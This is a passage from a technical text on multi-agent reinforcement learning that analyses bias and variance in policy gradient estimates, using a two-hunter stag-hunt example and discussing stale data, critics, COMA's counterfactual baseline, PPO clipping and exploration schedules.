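Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this correction on teams of units in the video game StarCraft. Their agents learn action values instead of following a policy gradient, but reusing stored experience causes the same problem. The program trains all the agents together, so it can store the probability of the other agents' actions with each experience. The correction is exact when every agent sees the full state, but only approximate under partial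 observation, because what the other agents have seen and done also depends on their earlier policies.

The weighted estimate can also be very noisy. In the one-round game, its variance is 5.1, compared with 2.9 for an estimate from fresh data collected with the new policies. In longer episodes, a policy gradient needs the product of the weights over all the steps. The average squared weight, which would be 1 with fresh data, is 1.64 for one round and about 141 for ten.

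Foerster and colleagues also tested an approach that needs less computation: giving each agent's value function a "fingerprint" of when the experience was collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the training iteration, the exploration rate and the policy version as possible fingerprints. A fingerprint helps a learned value function distinguish old experience from new, but it does not turn old trajectories into samples from the current joint policy.

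A policy gradient learner can avoid the problem by discarding its data after each update, provided all the agents update at the same time. This uses a lot of data, and large-scale training often uses slightly old data instead. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained a language model on computer-terminal tasks with data up to four policy versions old. They dropped any action that had become less than half or more than five times as likely since collection. This check is sensible with one learner, but with several it would need to cover every agent's probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting their simulated cars into two sets. One set learned while the other served as fixed reference players, and then the sets swapped roles, for ten rounds in all.

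An agent can sometimes spot stale data in its own record by comparing each action's average payoff between the older and newer halves of a batch, which takes almost no effort. A clear difference means that something outside the agent has changed. For example, hunter 1's average payoff from Stag was 2 in the old rounds and is 3.6 in the new ones.

### The policy uses only what the agent observes

An agent that sees only part of the state can compute its score from its observations, but if its policy also uses a memory, the score has to account for the memory too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes recurrent policies, which update a memory vector at each step from the previous vector and the new observation. The parameters of that update affect later actions, so the derivative has to go back through all the earlier memory updates. A program that goes back only a few steps to save computation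 gets a biased score.

Partial observation does not bias the estimate if the agent has the right input. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* for games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. The argument holds with hidden information and several agents, as long as the agent uses sampled returns.

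Peshkin and colleagues tested the method on a small soccer field with two learners against one opponent. Each learner saw only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. A central learner that estimated action values from the same two views behaved erratically, settling sometimes on a good policy and sometimes on a bad one. The two gradient learners did considerably better, even without memory. How close they came to the best possible play is unknown, because solving the game exactly would have taken too much computation.

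Partial observation does change what a zero gradient means. Suppose hunter 1 hunts alone for two days, cannot tell the days apart and remembers nothing. Two days of tracking bring in a stag worth 4, two days of trapping bring in hares worth 3, and one day of each brings in nothing. With probability p of tracking on either day, its expected return is

J₁ = 4p² + 3(1 − p)²

The slope with respect to p is 14p − 6, which is negative when p is below 3/7. A hunter that starts there and follows an unbiased gradient will end up trapping on both days, for a return of 3. Any small change from that policy lowers the return, but switching entirely to tracking would raise it to 4. The hunter has reached a local optimum that is not a Nash equilibrium, since it could gain by changing only its own policy. Peshkin and colleagues prove that such points can exist for teams with a shared reward.

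Full observation rules this out under certain conditions. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that see the state and directly adjust the probability of each action in each state. If every state also has some chance of occurring under every joint policy, then a joint policy is stationary exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. (At the edge of the allowed range, "stationary" means that no permitted small change has a positive slope.) If the lone hunter could see on day two that it had tracked on day one, it would learn to track again. Tracking on day one would then be worth 4, so it would learn to track on day one too.

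### Episodes run to the end

A discounted return can include rewards from infinitely many steps, but an agent can only observe finitely many. One solution is to end the episode after each step with probability 1 − γ and add up the rewards without discounting them. Step t then takes place with probability γᵗ, so its reward is weighted by γᵗ on average, as in the discounted sum. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* to get an unbiased estimate from finite episodes. With γ = 0.95, the average episode lasts 20 steps.

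The chance of stopping may also depend on the state and the actions, as it does in Giannou and colleagues' model. This chance is then part of the environment and contains no θᵢ. But discarding episodes because of how they went can bias the estimate. If hunter 1 deletes the rounds in which it earned nothing, its estimate averages −1/3 instead of −1/4, because the chance that a round is kept depends on θ₁ and the estimate includes no score for it.

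The more common solution is to cut every episode at a fixed number of steps, H. This gives an unbiased gradient for the return up to step H and a biased one for the full return. The error comes from the missing rewards. A reward at step h is worth at most γʰR, where R is the largest possible reward, and it would have multiplied h + 1 scores, each of length at most G. Adding these up from step H onwards, *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the error by

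G · R · γᴴ · [ (H + 1)/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)² ]

*A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) reaches the same bound in a slightly different form.

The bound can far exceed the actual error. Suppose the hunters repeat their game indefinitely at the starting policies with γ = 0.95. Hunter 1's true gradient is −0.25/(1 − 0.95) = −5, and stopping at step H loses a fraction γᴴ of it, so 90 steps bring the error below 1%. With G = 1/2 and R = 4, the bound guarantees this accuracy only after about 240 steps. At 100 steps it allows an error of 28, more than five times the gradient's magnitude. The gap arises because the bound must also hold for games in which an early action affects every later reward, while these hunters' early choices affect nothing later.

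*On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) analyzes truncation bias separately from noise. The noise depends on the trajectory drawn, while the bias is fixed for a given policy, and reducing it requires longer episodes.

For tasks without episodes, Baxter and Bartlett describe an estimate that multiplies each reward by the scores of only the last n actions, so it misses any effect that takes longer than n steps. In the game where hunter 2 copies hunter 1's last move, crediting each payoff only to the same round's action would give −0.5 instead of the correct zero. Raising n reduces the bias but increases the variance. GPOMDP, which discounts old scores by a factor β per step, has the same tradeoff. Its bias is small if 1/(1 − β) is longer than the time it takes for the effect of the starting state to fade.

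### The score and the return are the real ones

The score must be computed from the policy that chose the action. Suppose hunter 1's parameter gives p₁ = 0.5, but another part of the program makes it choose Stag 60% of the time. If hunter 1 uses scores of +1/2 and −1/2, its estimate averages 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0. The true gradient is −0.25 at p₁ = 0.5 and −0.24 at p₁ = 0.6.

This can happen by accident, when the software that generates actions and the software that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same action. It can also be deliberate, as when an agent mixes in random actions to explore. Giannou and colleagues show that an estimate computed with the mixed policy's score is unbiased for the mixed policy, but has a bias proportional to the share of random actions for the original policy.

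Importance weighting does work here, because the mismatch is in hunter 1's own probabilities. Weights of 0.5/0.6 for Stag and 0.5/0.4 for Hare restore the −0.25. The mismatch is also easy to detect, because correct scores average zero in every state and hunter 1's average 0.1. After 400 rounds the typical error of that average is 0.025, so 0.1 is clearly different from zero.

**Critics.** Replacing an agent's return with a critic's prediction can also bias the gradient estimate. Suppose hunter 1's critic learned its action values while hunter 2 was choosing Stag 80% of the time, so it estimates Stag at 3.2 and Hare at 3. Hunter 2 has since gone back to 50%, so Stag is really worth 2. If hunter 1 computes its gradient from the critic without sampling, it gets (1/4)(3.2 − 3) = +0.05. This estimate has no noise, but its sign is wrong, because the true gradient is (1/4)(2 − 3) = −0.25. A critic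 is always at some risk of this error when several agents are learning, because the true action values change whenever another agent updates.

Most methods add up the actual rewards for some number of steps and use the critic to predict the rest of the return, which is called bootstrapping. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, averages over different numbers of steps, with a setting λ that controls the mix. At λ = 1, it uses the full sampled return and the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline to subtract, so bootstrapping adds no bias. Lower values of λ usually reduce the noise but add more bias from the critic's errors.

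Wei and colleagues measured this trade in simulated control tasks with a single agent. They built a reference gradient from about two million trajectories and compared PPO with GRPO, a method that has no critic and compares the rewards of several trajectories from the same starting point. For each estimator they measured c, the cosine of the angle between its average and the reference gradient, and ν, its variance divided by the squared length of its average. A batch of B trajectories then has an expected cosine of about

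c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger B brings this closer to c but never above it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every measured version of PPO had a lower c than GRPO from update 500 on, and PPO had the lower ν in 66 of 90 comparisons. The version that relied most on its critic lost more alignment as training went on. PPO usually did better with small batches, but at the largest batch sizes GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons across the control tasks. These results all involved one learner, and a critic that also has to keep up with other learners could well do worse.

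PPO usually takes several steps on the same batch, and it uses clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. Clipping ignores a sample once the probability of its action has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction that sample's update pushes it. It has no effect on the first step, because the policy hasn't changed yet, but it can have a large effect on later steps. Suppose hunter 1 collected a batch at p₁ = 0.5 and has since moved to 0.39, while hunter 2 has stayed at 0.5. Hunter 1 subtracts its average payoff of 2.5, which does not bias the estimate.

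| Outcome in the batch | Share | Payoff minus 2.5 | New probability of hunter 1's action ÷ old | Gradient without clipping | Gradient with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 1/4 | +1.5 | 0.78 | +0.178 | +0.178 |
| Stag, Hare | 1/4 | −2.5 | 0.78 | −0.297 | 0 |
| Hare, either | 1/2 | +0.5 | 1.22 | −0.119 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.238 | +0.178 |

The unclipped total is the true gradient at the new policy. Clipping has removed all the samples that would lower the probability of Stag and kept the one that would raise it, so the clipped total points back towards the old policy. PPO does this by design, to keep the policy near the one that collected the data. But the clipped total is not an estimate of the own gradient, so results that assume an unbiased gradient do not automatically apply to it.

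### Testing against finite differences

A developer can check most of these conditions at once by adjusting the parameters one at a time and measuring the slope directly. This is too slow for learning but practical as an occasional check. Because it does not use scores, a mistake in the score cannot affect it.

1. Stop all the agents from learning, and save their parameters.
2. Run many episodes and average agent i's gradient estimate, using exactly the code that training uses.
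3. Raise one of agent i's parameters by a small amount δ, run many episodes and average the return. Do the same with the parameter lowered by δ.
4. Divide the difference between the two averages by 2δ, and compare it with the matching entry of the estimate.

For a large network, the developer can move all the parameters together along a random direction and compare the result with the estimate's component in that direction.

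A δ of 0.5 gives hunter 1 an average of −0.245, as it did with the one-point perturbation estimate. Bringing the typical error down to 0.01 takes about 45,000 rounds on each side, while the score-function estimate needs about 21,000 rounds for the same precision. A δ of 0.1 would remove almost all of the bias but would need over a million rounds on each side to be as precise. Large faults take far fewer rounds to find. A few hundred would be enough to detect the error of 0.4 caused by the stale data above.

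If training reuses old data, step 2 has to reuse it too, or the test will pass even though training goes wrong. If training cuts episodes at 100 steps, the episodes in step 3 should be longer, because two runs with the same cut will agree even if the cut biases the estimate.

The check needs the most care when agents share parameters. If the developer freezes hunter 2 at p₂ = 0.5 and changes only hunter 1's copy of θ, the finite difference is −0.245 and the estimate appears to pass. Changing θ everywhere the program uses it gives +0.245. Running both versions is useful because any gap between them means that the agent's parameters affect the game other than through its own actions. The same comparison detects an opponent that reads θ₁, as long as the developer stops the opponent from learning but still lets it read θ₁.

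A small discrepancy may be tolerable, since Mazumdar and colleagues note that for almost all games, slightly biased gradients do not greatly change how learners behave near an equilibrium. Reaching the equilibrium exactly is harder. Giannou and colleagues prove that learners starting near certain equilibria converge to them when the step size shrinks as 1/nᵖ, where n is the number of updates and p is at most 1. If the bias shrinks as 1/nᵇ, their proof requires p + b to exceed 1, so the guarantee does not cover a bias that never shrinks.

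## Reducing noise, and what other agents' actions add

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. Hunter 1's basic estimate has a variance of 2.0625, which comes partly from hunter 1's own random choice and partly from hunter 2's.

We can separate the two by holding hunter 2's action fixed. When hunter 2 chooses Stag, hunter 1's estimate is +2 or −1.5 with equal chance, which averages +0.25. When hunter 2 chooses Hare, the estimate is 0 or −1.5 with equal chance, which averages −0.75. These averages lie 0.5 above and below the overall mean of −0.25, so hunter 2's choice contributes a variance of 0.25. The remaining 1.8125 comes from hunter 1's choice. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) splits the variance this way for any number of agents, with a further part for the random state. It shows that subtracting a baseline can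 reduce only the part that comes from the agent's own choice.

### What a baseline may depend on

A baseline b is a number that the agent subtracts from its return before multiplying by the score, so the estimate becomes (R − b) · z. This leaves the average unchanged if b · z averages zero. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all agents other than i, and let b depend on the state and on a₋ᵢ. Then the average of b · z is

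Σ P(s, a₋ᵢ) · b(s, a₋ᵢ) · [ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · ∂ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)/∂θᵢ ]

where the outer sum runs over states and the others' actions, and the inner sum over agent i's own actions. The baseline stands outside the brackets because it is the same number whatever agent i does. The sum in brackets is the average score in state s, which is always zero. The whole expression is therefore zero, for any function b.

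The proof fails if b depends on the agent's own current action. Suppose hunter 1 subtracts its average payoff for the action it chose, which is 2 for Stag and 3 for Hare. The difference averages zero after either action, so the gradient estimate also averages zero, although the true gradient is −0.25.

A baseline can also depend on the agent's own action indirectly. The proof assumes the agents choose at the same time. If hunter 2 instead moved second and copied hunter 1, a baseline that used hunter 2's action would in effect use hunter 1's. For the same reason, the baseline for step t must not use the others' later actions, which may depend on what agent i did at step t.

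Another indirect route is an average that includes the current round. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) compares two baselines from language-model training, where a program samples G answers to one prompt. Subtracting the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers keeps the estimate unbiased, while subtracting the mean of all G multiplies the average estimate by (G − 1)/G. If hunter 1 subtracted the mean reward of a ten-round batch, its estimate would average −0.225 instead of −0.25. This does little harm, because a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

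### Four estimates in the hunters' game

The simplest baseline is the average return, here 2.5, which an independent learner can estimate from its own record. If hunter 1 also sees hunter 2's action, it can use a separate average for each action: 3.5 when hunter 2 chooses Stag (halfway between 4 and 3) and 1.5 when hunter 2 chooses Hare (halfway between 0 and 3). The table gives the variance with each baseline and the number of rounds needed to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gradient.

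| Quantity multiplied by the score | Variance from hunter 1's choice | Variance from hunter 2's choice | Total | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1.8125 | 0.25 | 2.0625 | 3,300 |
| Payoff − 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 800 |
| Payoff − 3.5 or 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 400 |
| Exact own-action value − 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting 2.5 also lets hunter 1 learn from a failed stag hunt. The estimate is then −1.25 instead of zero, so hunter 1 immediately becomes less likely to choose Stag. This doesn't help a bidder that loses every auction, because its average return is also zero.

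The last row replaces the payoff with the own-action value, which is the expected return from an action given the other agents' current policies. Stag is worth 2 and Hare 3, so the estimate is exact whichever action is taken. It is (2 − 2.5) × 0.5 = −0.25 after Stag and (3 − 2.5) × (−0.5) = −0.25 after Hare.

Hunter 1 doesn't know p₂, so it has to estimate the value of Stag, 4p₂, by averaging its payoffs from Stag, each of which is 4 or 0. After n rounds it has about n/2 such payoffs, and a gradient computed from their average has a variance of about 0.5/n. This is no better than the variance from subtracting 2.5 from each payoff. To do better, hunter 1 would have to include older rounds, which would bias the estimate because hunter 2 had a different policy then.

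### Own-action critics and joint critics

An own-action critic predicts an agent's return from the state and that agent's own action. A joint critic also takes the other agents' actions as input. For hunter 1, a joint critic learns the payoff table: 4, 0, 3 and 3.

If both critics are exact, their gradient estimates have the same average, but the joint critic's estimate is noisier. Kuba and colleagues show that the extra variance in a given state is the average of

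zᵢ² · [ Q(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ]²

where Q is the joint value and Qᵢ the own-action value. After Hare, both values are 3. After Stag, the joint value is 4 or 0 and the own-action value is 2, so the squared difference is 4. The average squared difference is 2, and multiplying it by the squared score of 1/4 gives 0.5. Without a baseline, the variance is indeed 2.0625 with the joint critic and 1.5625 with the own-action critic.

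Their main theorem bounds this excess over a whole discounted episode with n agents:

excess ≤ (n − 1) · (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here B is the greatest length of agent i's score, and ε is the most any one agent's choice can move the expected return from its average over that agent's choices, with everyone else's actions fixed. The bound is linear in the number of agents and quadratic in ε, which measures the effect of each agent's exploration.

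A simple team game reaches the upper bound, which shows that the noise can really grow with the number of agents. Suppose n agents each choose 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and all of them receive the total as their reward. With logistic policies, each agent's gradient is 0.25, however large the team. With a joint critic and the average return as the baseline, the variance of each agent's gradient estimate is (n − 1)/16. At 101 agents the typical error is 2.5, ten times the gradient. With an exact own-action critic and the same baseline, the estimate has no noise. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the reduction in noise from a critic that leaves out agents with no bearing on agent i's choice. The reduction is strictly positive under mild conditions and grows with the variability of the parts left out.

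Joint critics are popular in spite of this, for a reason given in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). Once every agent's action is part of the input, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy, so the environment is stationary even while all the agents are learning. In the hunters' game, the joint value of Stag against Stag is 4 whatever hunter 2 learns, and one visit to each cell is enough to fill in the table. An own-action critic has to keep updating its value for Stag, 4p₂, because p₂ changes as hunter 2 learns.

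Lowe and colleagues also write that a joint critic reduces the variance of the gradient. Their apparent conflict with Kuba and colleagues comes from different assumptions. Kuba and colleagues assume exact critics, while Lowe and colleagues consider an agent that must learn from returns, which vary much less once the others' actions are known. A joint critic is therefore easier to learn than an own-action critic, but it passes on more noise to the policy. An own-action critic also goes out of date. In games with more than one step, joint values do too, because they include later rewards that depend on how everyone will act.

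### The counterfactual baseline

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, combines a joint critic with a baseline that uses the others' actions. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed it for teams that share one reward and train together in a simulator. Each agent multiplies its score by

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | s) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′)

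where the sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken. The second term is the average value over agent i's own choice, with the other agents' actions left as they were. (Under partial observation, πᵢ uses the agent's own history instead of s.) The figures of 3.5 and 1.5 in the hunters' game are this baseline.

The idea comes from difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Computing them requires choosing that default and having either a simulator that can replay the moment with a different action or an estimate of the reward function. COMA uses its critic to make the comparison and averages over the agent's own policy, so it doesn't need a replay or a default action.

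COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent i's actions. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, while a network with one output for each joint action would need 10⁵. One pass through the critic gives every value in the formula.

In the coin-tossing team, COMA's baseline removes everything the other agents contributed, leaving only agent i's own choice minus 1/2, and the estimate is exactly 0.25 in every round, for any number of agents. More generally, Kuba and colleagues prove that COMA's variance exceeds that of an own-action critic without a baseline by at most (εᵢB)²/(1 − γ²), where εᵢ measures the effect of agent i's choice alone. This bound no longer contains the factor n − 1, but εᵢ can be large, for instance when one agent can make up for everyone else's mistakes.

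Foerster and colleagues tested COMA's counterfactual baseline in StarCraft battles by replacing it with the average value of the state, while keeping the joint critic. Over 35 training runs for each method and map, COMA won more often on all four maps: 87% against 83%, 81% against 71%, 82% against 76%, and 47% against 39%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the third. The results favour the counterfactual baseline, but less decisively than the paper's phrase "strictly dominates" suggests.

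### The least noisy baseline

COMA's baseline is not the one with the lowest variance. Kuba and colleagues derive the best baseline that may depend on the state and the others' actions:

b* = (average of Q(s, a) · zᵢ²) / (average of zᵢ²)

Both averages are over agent i's own action. For a policy with many parameters, zᵢ² is the squared length of the score. The formula gives more weight to actions with large scores, which are usually the unlikely ones. For a logistic choice between two actions, it weights each action's return by the probability of the other action.

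At p₁ = 1/2 this makes no difference. If hunter 1 instead chooses Stag with probability 0.9 while hunter 2 stays at 0.5, the gradient becomes −0.09.

| Baseline | Amount subtracted | Variance | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.793 | 9,800 |
| Average return | 2.1 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| Average return given hunter 2's action (COMA) | 3.9 or 0.3 | 0.320 | 4,000 |
| Best without seeing hunter 2's action | 2.9 | 0.036 | 440 |
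| Best given hunter 2's action | 3.1 or 2.7 | 0.032 | 400 |

Here hunter 1 does worse with COMA's baseline than with a plain average that ignores hunter 2. The cause is the one round in twenty in which both hunters choose Hare. COMA's baseline is then only 0.3, because hunter 1 usually chooses Stag, which earns nothing when hunter 2 chooses Hare. The payoff of 3 exceeds this baseline by 2.7, and multiplying that difference by a score of −0.9 gives an estimate of −2.43, which is 27 times the size of the gradient.

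Seeing more can therefore hurt if the agent uses the information badly. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that the lowest attainable variance never rises when the baseline can use more information, so seeing more cannot hurt an agent that uses the best baseline. In the table, seeing hunter 2's action lowers this minimum only from 0.036 to 0.032.

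*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for learners that join teammates outside their control. In its example, two learners and four teammates earn a reward of 1 if all six choose the same number. The teammates lean towards 0 in some episodes and towards 1 in others. When the learners choose 0 with probability 0.8, a baseline that uses the teammates' history cuts the variance of the estimated advantage of choosing 0 (its return minus the baseline) from 0.221 to 0.124. When the learners choose 0 with probability 0.2, the same baseline raises the variance to about 0.265.

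McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that such a baseline usually helps, because it works best for the actions the policy takes most often. The hunters' game shows a gap in this argument. At p₁ = 0.9, seeing hunter 2's action reduces the variance of hunter 1's advantage, weighted by how often hunter 1 takes each action, from 3.6 to 0.36. But the variance of the gradient more than triples, because the rare action's squared score is 81 times as large as the common one's. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't analysed the gradient itself.

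Their experiments are more encouraging, since critics given the teammates' histories matched or beat critics without them in every task. With the histories, one of the two learning methods did significantly better alongside three of four types of teammate in a grid-world stag hunt, and the other did so alongside all five types in a StarCraft battle. A critic with more information may also predict returns more accurately, so these gains may not come from the baseline.

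Kuba and colleagues illustrate their own baseline with three actions, which have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and returns of 2, 1 and 100. COMA subtracts 11.7, and the best baseline is about 43.7. This cuts the variance by a third, from about 1,020 to 673. (The paper prints 1,015 for the first figure.)

They then modified COMA and multi-agent PPO to use a version that takes less computation. It uses the score with respect to the network's final outputs instead of all its weights, so the calculation involves about ten numbers instead of about ten thousand. COMA became more stable and got higher rewards on three easy StarCraft maps. On one hard map, PPO's win rate rose from zero to 90%. That PPO used a critic of joint action values instead of its usual advantage estimator, so the zero may not be a good guide to how ordinary PPO would perform.

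The measured noise fell much more in some StarCraft battles than on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. On one StarCraft map, the standard deviation of the gradient's length dropped by two thirds. On the four robots, it dropped by only 3% to 9%, which is within two standard errors in each case. This standard deviation is also an indirect measure of noise, since the gradient's length changes as the policy improves.

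In practice, the best baseline, b*, can depend mostly on the action with the least data. If hunter 1 chooses Hare once in a hundred rounds, b* is almost entirely the return from Hare. Low variance at one policy also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows that, over a limited number of updates, learning can be slower and less stable with the minimum-variance baseline than with an ordinary average return as the baseline.

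### Noise in large teams

Lowe and colleagues give an example of how quickly coordination becomes hard to learn as the number of agents grows. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and all of them receive a reward of 1 if everyone chose 1, and 0 otherwise. A round in which anyone chose 0 gives a gradient estimate of zero, so the chance that one round's estimate points in the right direction is 0.5ᴺ. This is one in 1,024 for ten agents and about one in a million for twenty.

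The published proposition describes a slightly different game, which rewards the agents whenever all their actions match. In that game the true gradient at the starting point is zero, because the contributions from all-0 and all-1 cancel, so no step is correct. The proof uses the all-1 reward instead, with no mention of the change.

In the corrected game, the variance falls as N grows because almost every estimate is zero. But the gradient also shrinks relative to the typical error, with a ratio of 1/√(2ᴺ − 1). Two agents need 300 rounds to bring the error down to a tenth of the gradient, and ten agents need about 102,000. A baseline that uses the others' actions only doubles an agent's number of useful rounds, by letting it also learn from rounds in which it chose 0 and everyone else chose 1.

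Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how noise grows with the number of agents in a game where N agents each send one unit of demand to one of N resources and share a penalty for congestion. The variance of an ordinary gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, slightly faster than in proportion to N.

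Their remedy uses engineering knowledge instead of observed actions. In a data centre, for example, queueing theory can give a rough target load for each server. The method compares the actual loads with these targets. If a dispatcher sends a job to a server that is already above its target, the dispatcher becomes less likely to do so again, whatever reward the team received. This guidance depends only on the servers that the dispatcher affects, and its variance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. The full update is a weighted average of the guidance, with weight α, and the ordinary gradient estimate, with weight 1 − α.

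The method needs to know a good deal that an independent learner doesn't:

- a description of the system's state in which each entry changes by only a limited amount per step;
- a target for that state which doesn't depend on the agents' policies;
- an assurance that moving towards the target improves the team's return;
- a formula for how each agent's action changes the state.

Yang and Liu prove that if these conditions hold and the policies are flexible enough, the guidance doesn't move the points where the gradient is zero. At other points, the update is a biased estimate of the agent's own gradient.

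The proof that the noise stays bounded lets α approach 1 as the team grows, so the actual reward has less and less weight. With α fixed at 0.9, as in the large experiments, the ordinary estimate would still contribute 0.1² × 5,700 = 57 to the variance in the congestion game with 1,500 agents, while the guidance would contribute less than 2. That is a hundredfold reduction in the ordinary estimate's contribution, but the contribution still grows with N. The argument that the number of updates doesn't depend on N therefore has a gap, because it assumes a fixed α but uses the variance at the best α.

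On job scheduling and power dispatch, the method came within 10% of its final reward in fewer than 10 episodes on average, at every size up to 1,500 agents. In scheduling, it did about as well as two versions of PPO with two agents and better than both with ten, scoring −9.7 compared with about −29.

### Other uses of observed actions

An agent that knows its own reward function can work out what its other actions would have earned. If hunter 1 knows its half of the payoff table and sees hunter 2 choose Hare, it knows that Stag would have paid 0 and Hare 3, whichever it chose. It can then skip the score and compute the gradient against that choice directly:

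p₁(1 − p₁) · (0 − 3)

At p₁ = 1/2 this is −0.75, and after hunter 2 chooses Stag it is +0.25. The average is −0.25 and the variance is 0.25. The method removes all the noise caused by hunter 1's own choice, whatever its policy. At p₁ = 0.9, the variance is 0.032, the same as with the best baseline, and hunter 1 can learn the rare action's value without trying it. In some zero-sum games, seeing the opponent's actions also speeds up convergence.

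In a game with several steps, a different action would have led to different states and different replies, so besides the reward function, the agent needs a model of the environment and of the other agents, or a simulator it can rewind. Foerster and colleagues point out that neither StarCraft nor the real world allows this.

Observed actions also let an agent fit a model of the others' policies. In the hunters' game, the model is one number, the fraction of rounds in which hunter 2 chose Stag. If that fraction is 0.48 over the last 100 rounds, hunter 1 can estimate the value of Stag as 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 and its gradient as (1.92 − 3)/4 = −0.27. Averaging the direct calculation over those rounds gives the same result, so the model adds nothing here. A model helps when data from one state can improve estimates in another, or when data from older rounds can improve the current estimate. But using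 older rounds also brings back the bias from stale data.

Lowe and colleagues use fitted models in MADDPG, their method in which each agent has a joint critic. Training that critic requires the actions the other agents would take in the next state, which normally come from those agents' policies. In the variant with models, each agent learns to predict the others' actions instead. Before each update of the critic, it takes one step on the latest data to raise the probability that its model gives to the actions it observed.

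"Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments" tested learned models of other agents' policies on a task in which one agent names a landmark and another has to walk to it. The speaker's model of the listener remained quite inaccurate, yet the pair succeeded as often as with the true policies and took little longer to learn. This is one cooperative task with two agents, so inaccurate models may not work as well against opponents who gain from being unpredictable. The model also takes the other agent's observations as input, so observing its actions alone is not enough.

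### Policies that are nearly deterministic

Noise becomes a particular problem as a policy settles on one action. Giannou and colleagues bound the variance of REINFORCE for agents that adjust their action probabilities directly:

variance ≤ 24A / (κζ⁴)

- A is the number of actions the agent can choose from.
- κ is the smallest probability that its policy gives to any action in any state.
- ζ is the smallest chance, over all states and joint actions, that the episode ends after a step.

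All rewards lie between −1 and 1. When the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the score of an action is 1 divided by its probability. An action with probability κ is chosen in a fraction κ of the rounds and has a squared score of 1/κ², so it contributes about 1/κ to the variance. The fourth power of ζ comes from the length of the episode, which can average up to 1/ζ steps. Both the return and the sum of the scores can grow in proportion to that length, and the variance involves the square of their product.

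In a simple game, the bound is far above the actual noise but grows by a similar factor. With hunter 1's payoffs divided by 4 to fit the range, moving p₁ from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the variance from about 1.3 to 56, a 43-fold increase, and the bound from 96 to 4,800, a 50-fold increase.

Logistic parameters make this problem harder to see but do not remove it. The score never exceeds 1 in size, so the variance stays small, but the gradient shrinks as p₁ approaches 1. At p₁ = 0.99 the gradient is −0.0099, and without a baseline hunter 1 needs about 91,000 rounds to measure it to within 10%, compared with 3,300 at p₁ = 0.5.

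A common remedy is forced exploration, in which, with probability ε, the agent ignores its policy and picks an action uniformly at random. Every action then has a probability of at least ε/A. Substituting ε/A for κ gives a variance of at most 24A²/(εζ⁴), which is of order 1/ε. But the random actions also introduce a bias of order ε.

Much of this bias can come from the other agents' exploration. Suppose hunter 2's policy chooses Stag with probability 0.9. Hunter 1's expected return then rises with p₁ at the rate 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6. If hunter 2 explores at rate ε, it chooses Stag with probability 0.9 − 0.4ε, and the rate becomes 0.6 − 1.6ε. At ε = 0.1 hunter 1 measures 0.44. Above ε = 0.375 the rate is negative, and hunter 1 learns to hunt hare because its partner's random choices make Stag too risky. *3DPG* (2022) describes the same danger for MADDPG, whose agents adapt to random actions that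 don't represent the others' real policies if exploration never fades.

Exploration therefore has to decrease during training, but not too fast. In COMA's StarCraft experiments, ε fell from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 episodes. Giannou and colleagues derive the best rate of decrease near a sufficiently stable equilibrium, with a step size that shrinks as 1/n after n episodes. The bias contributes an error of order ε to the squared distance from equilibrium, and the noise contributes one of order 1/(εn). The two balance when ε shrinks as 1/√n, and the expected squared distance then also falls as 1/√n. With unbiased estimates of bounded variance, it would fall as 1/n. Under these guarantees, reducing the squared distance tenfold takes about a hundred times as many episodes with forced exploration, instead of ten times.

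## Choosing step sizes and predicting the outcome in general-sum games

A single learner that takes small steps along an unbiased, low-noise gradient estimate increases its expected return until it reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Several learners are not guaranteed to reach such a point, because each follows the gradient of its own expected return while the others' updates change that gradient. There may be no single function that their combined updates increase.

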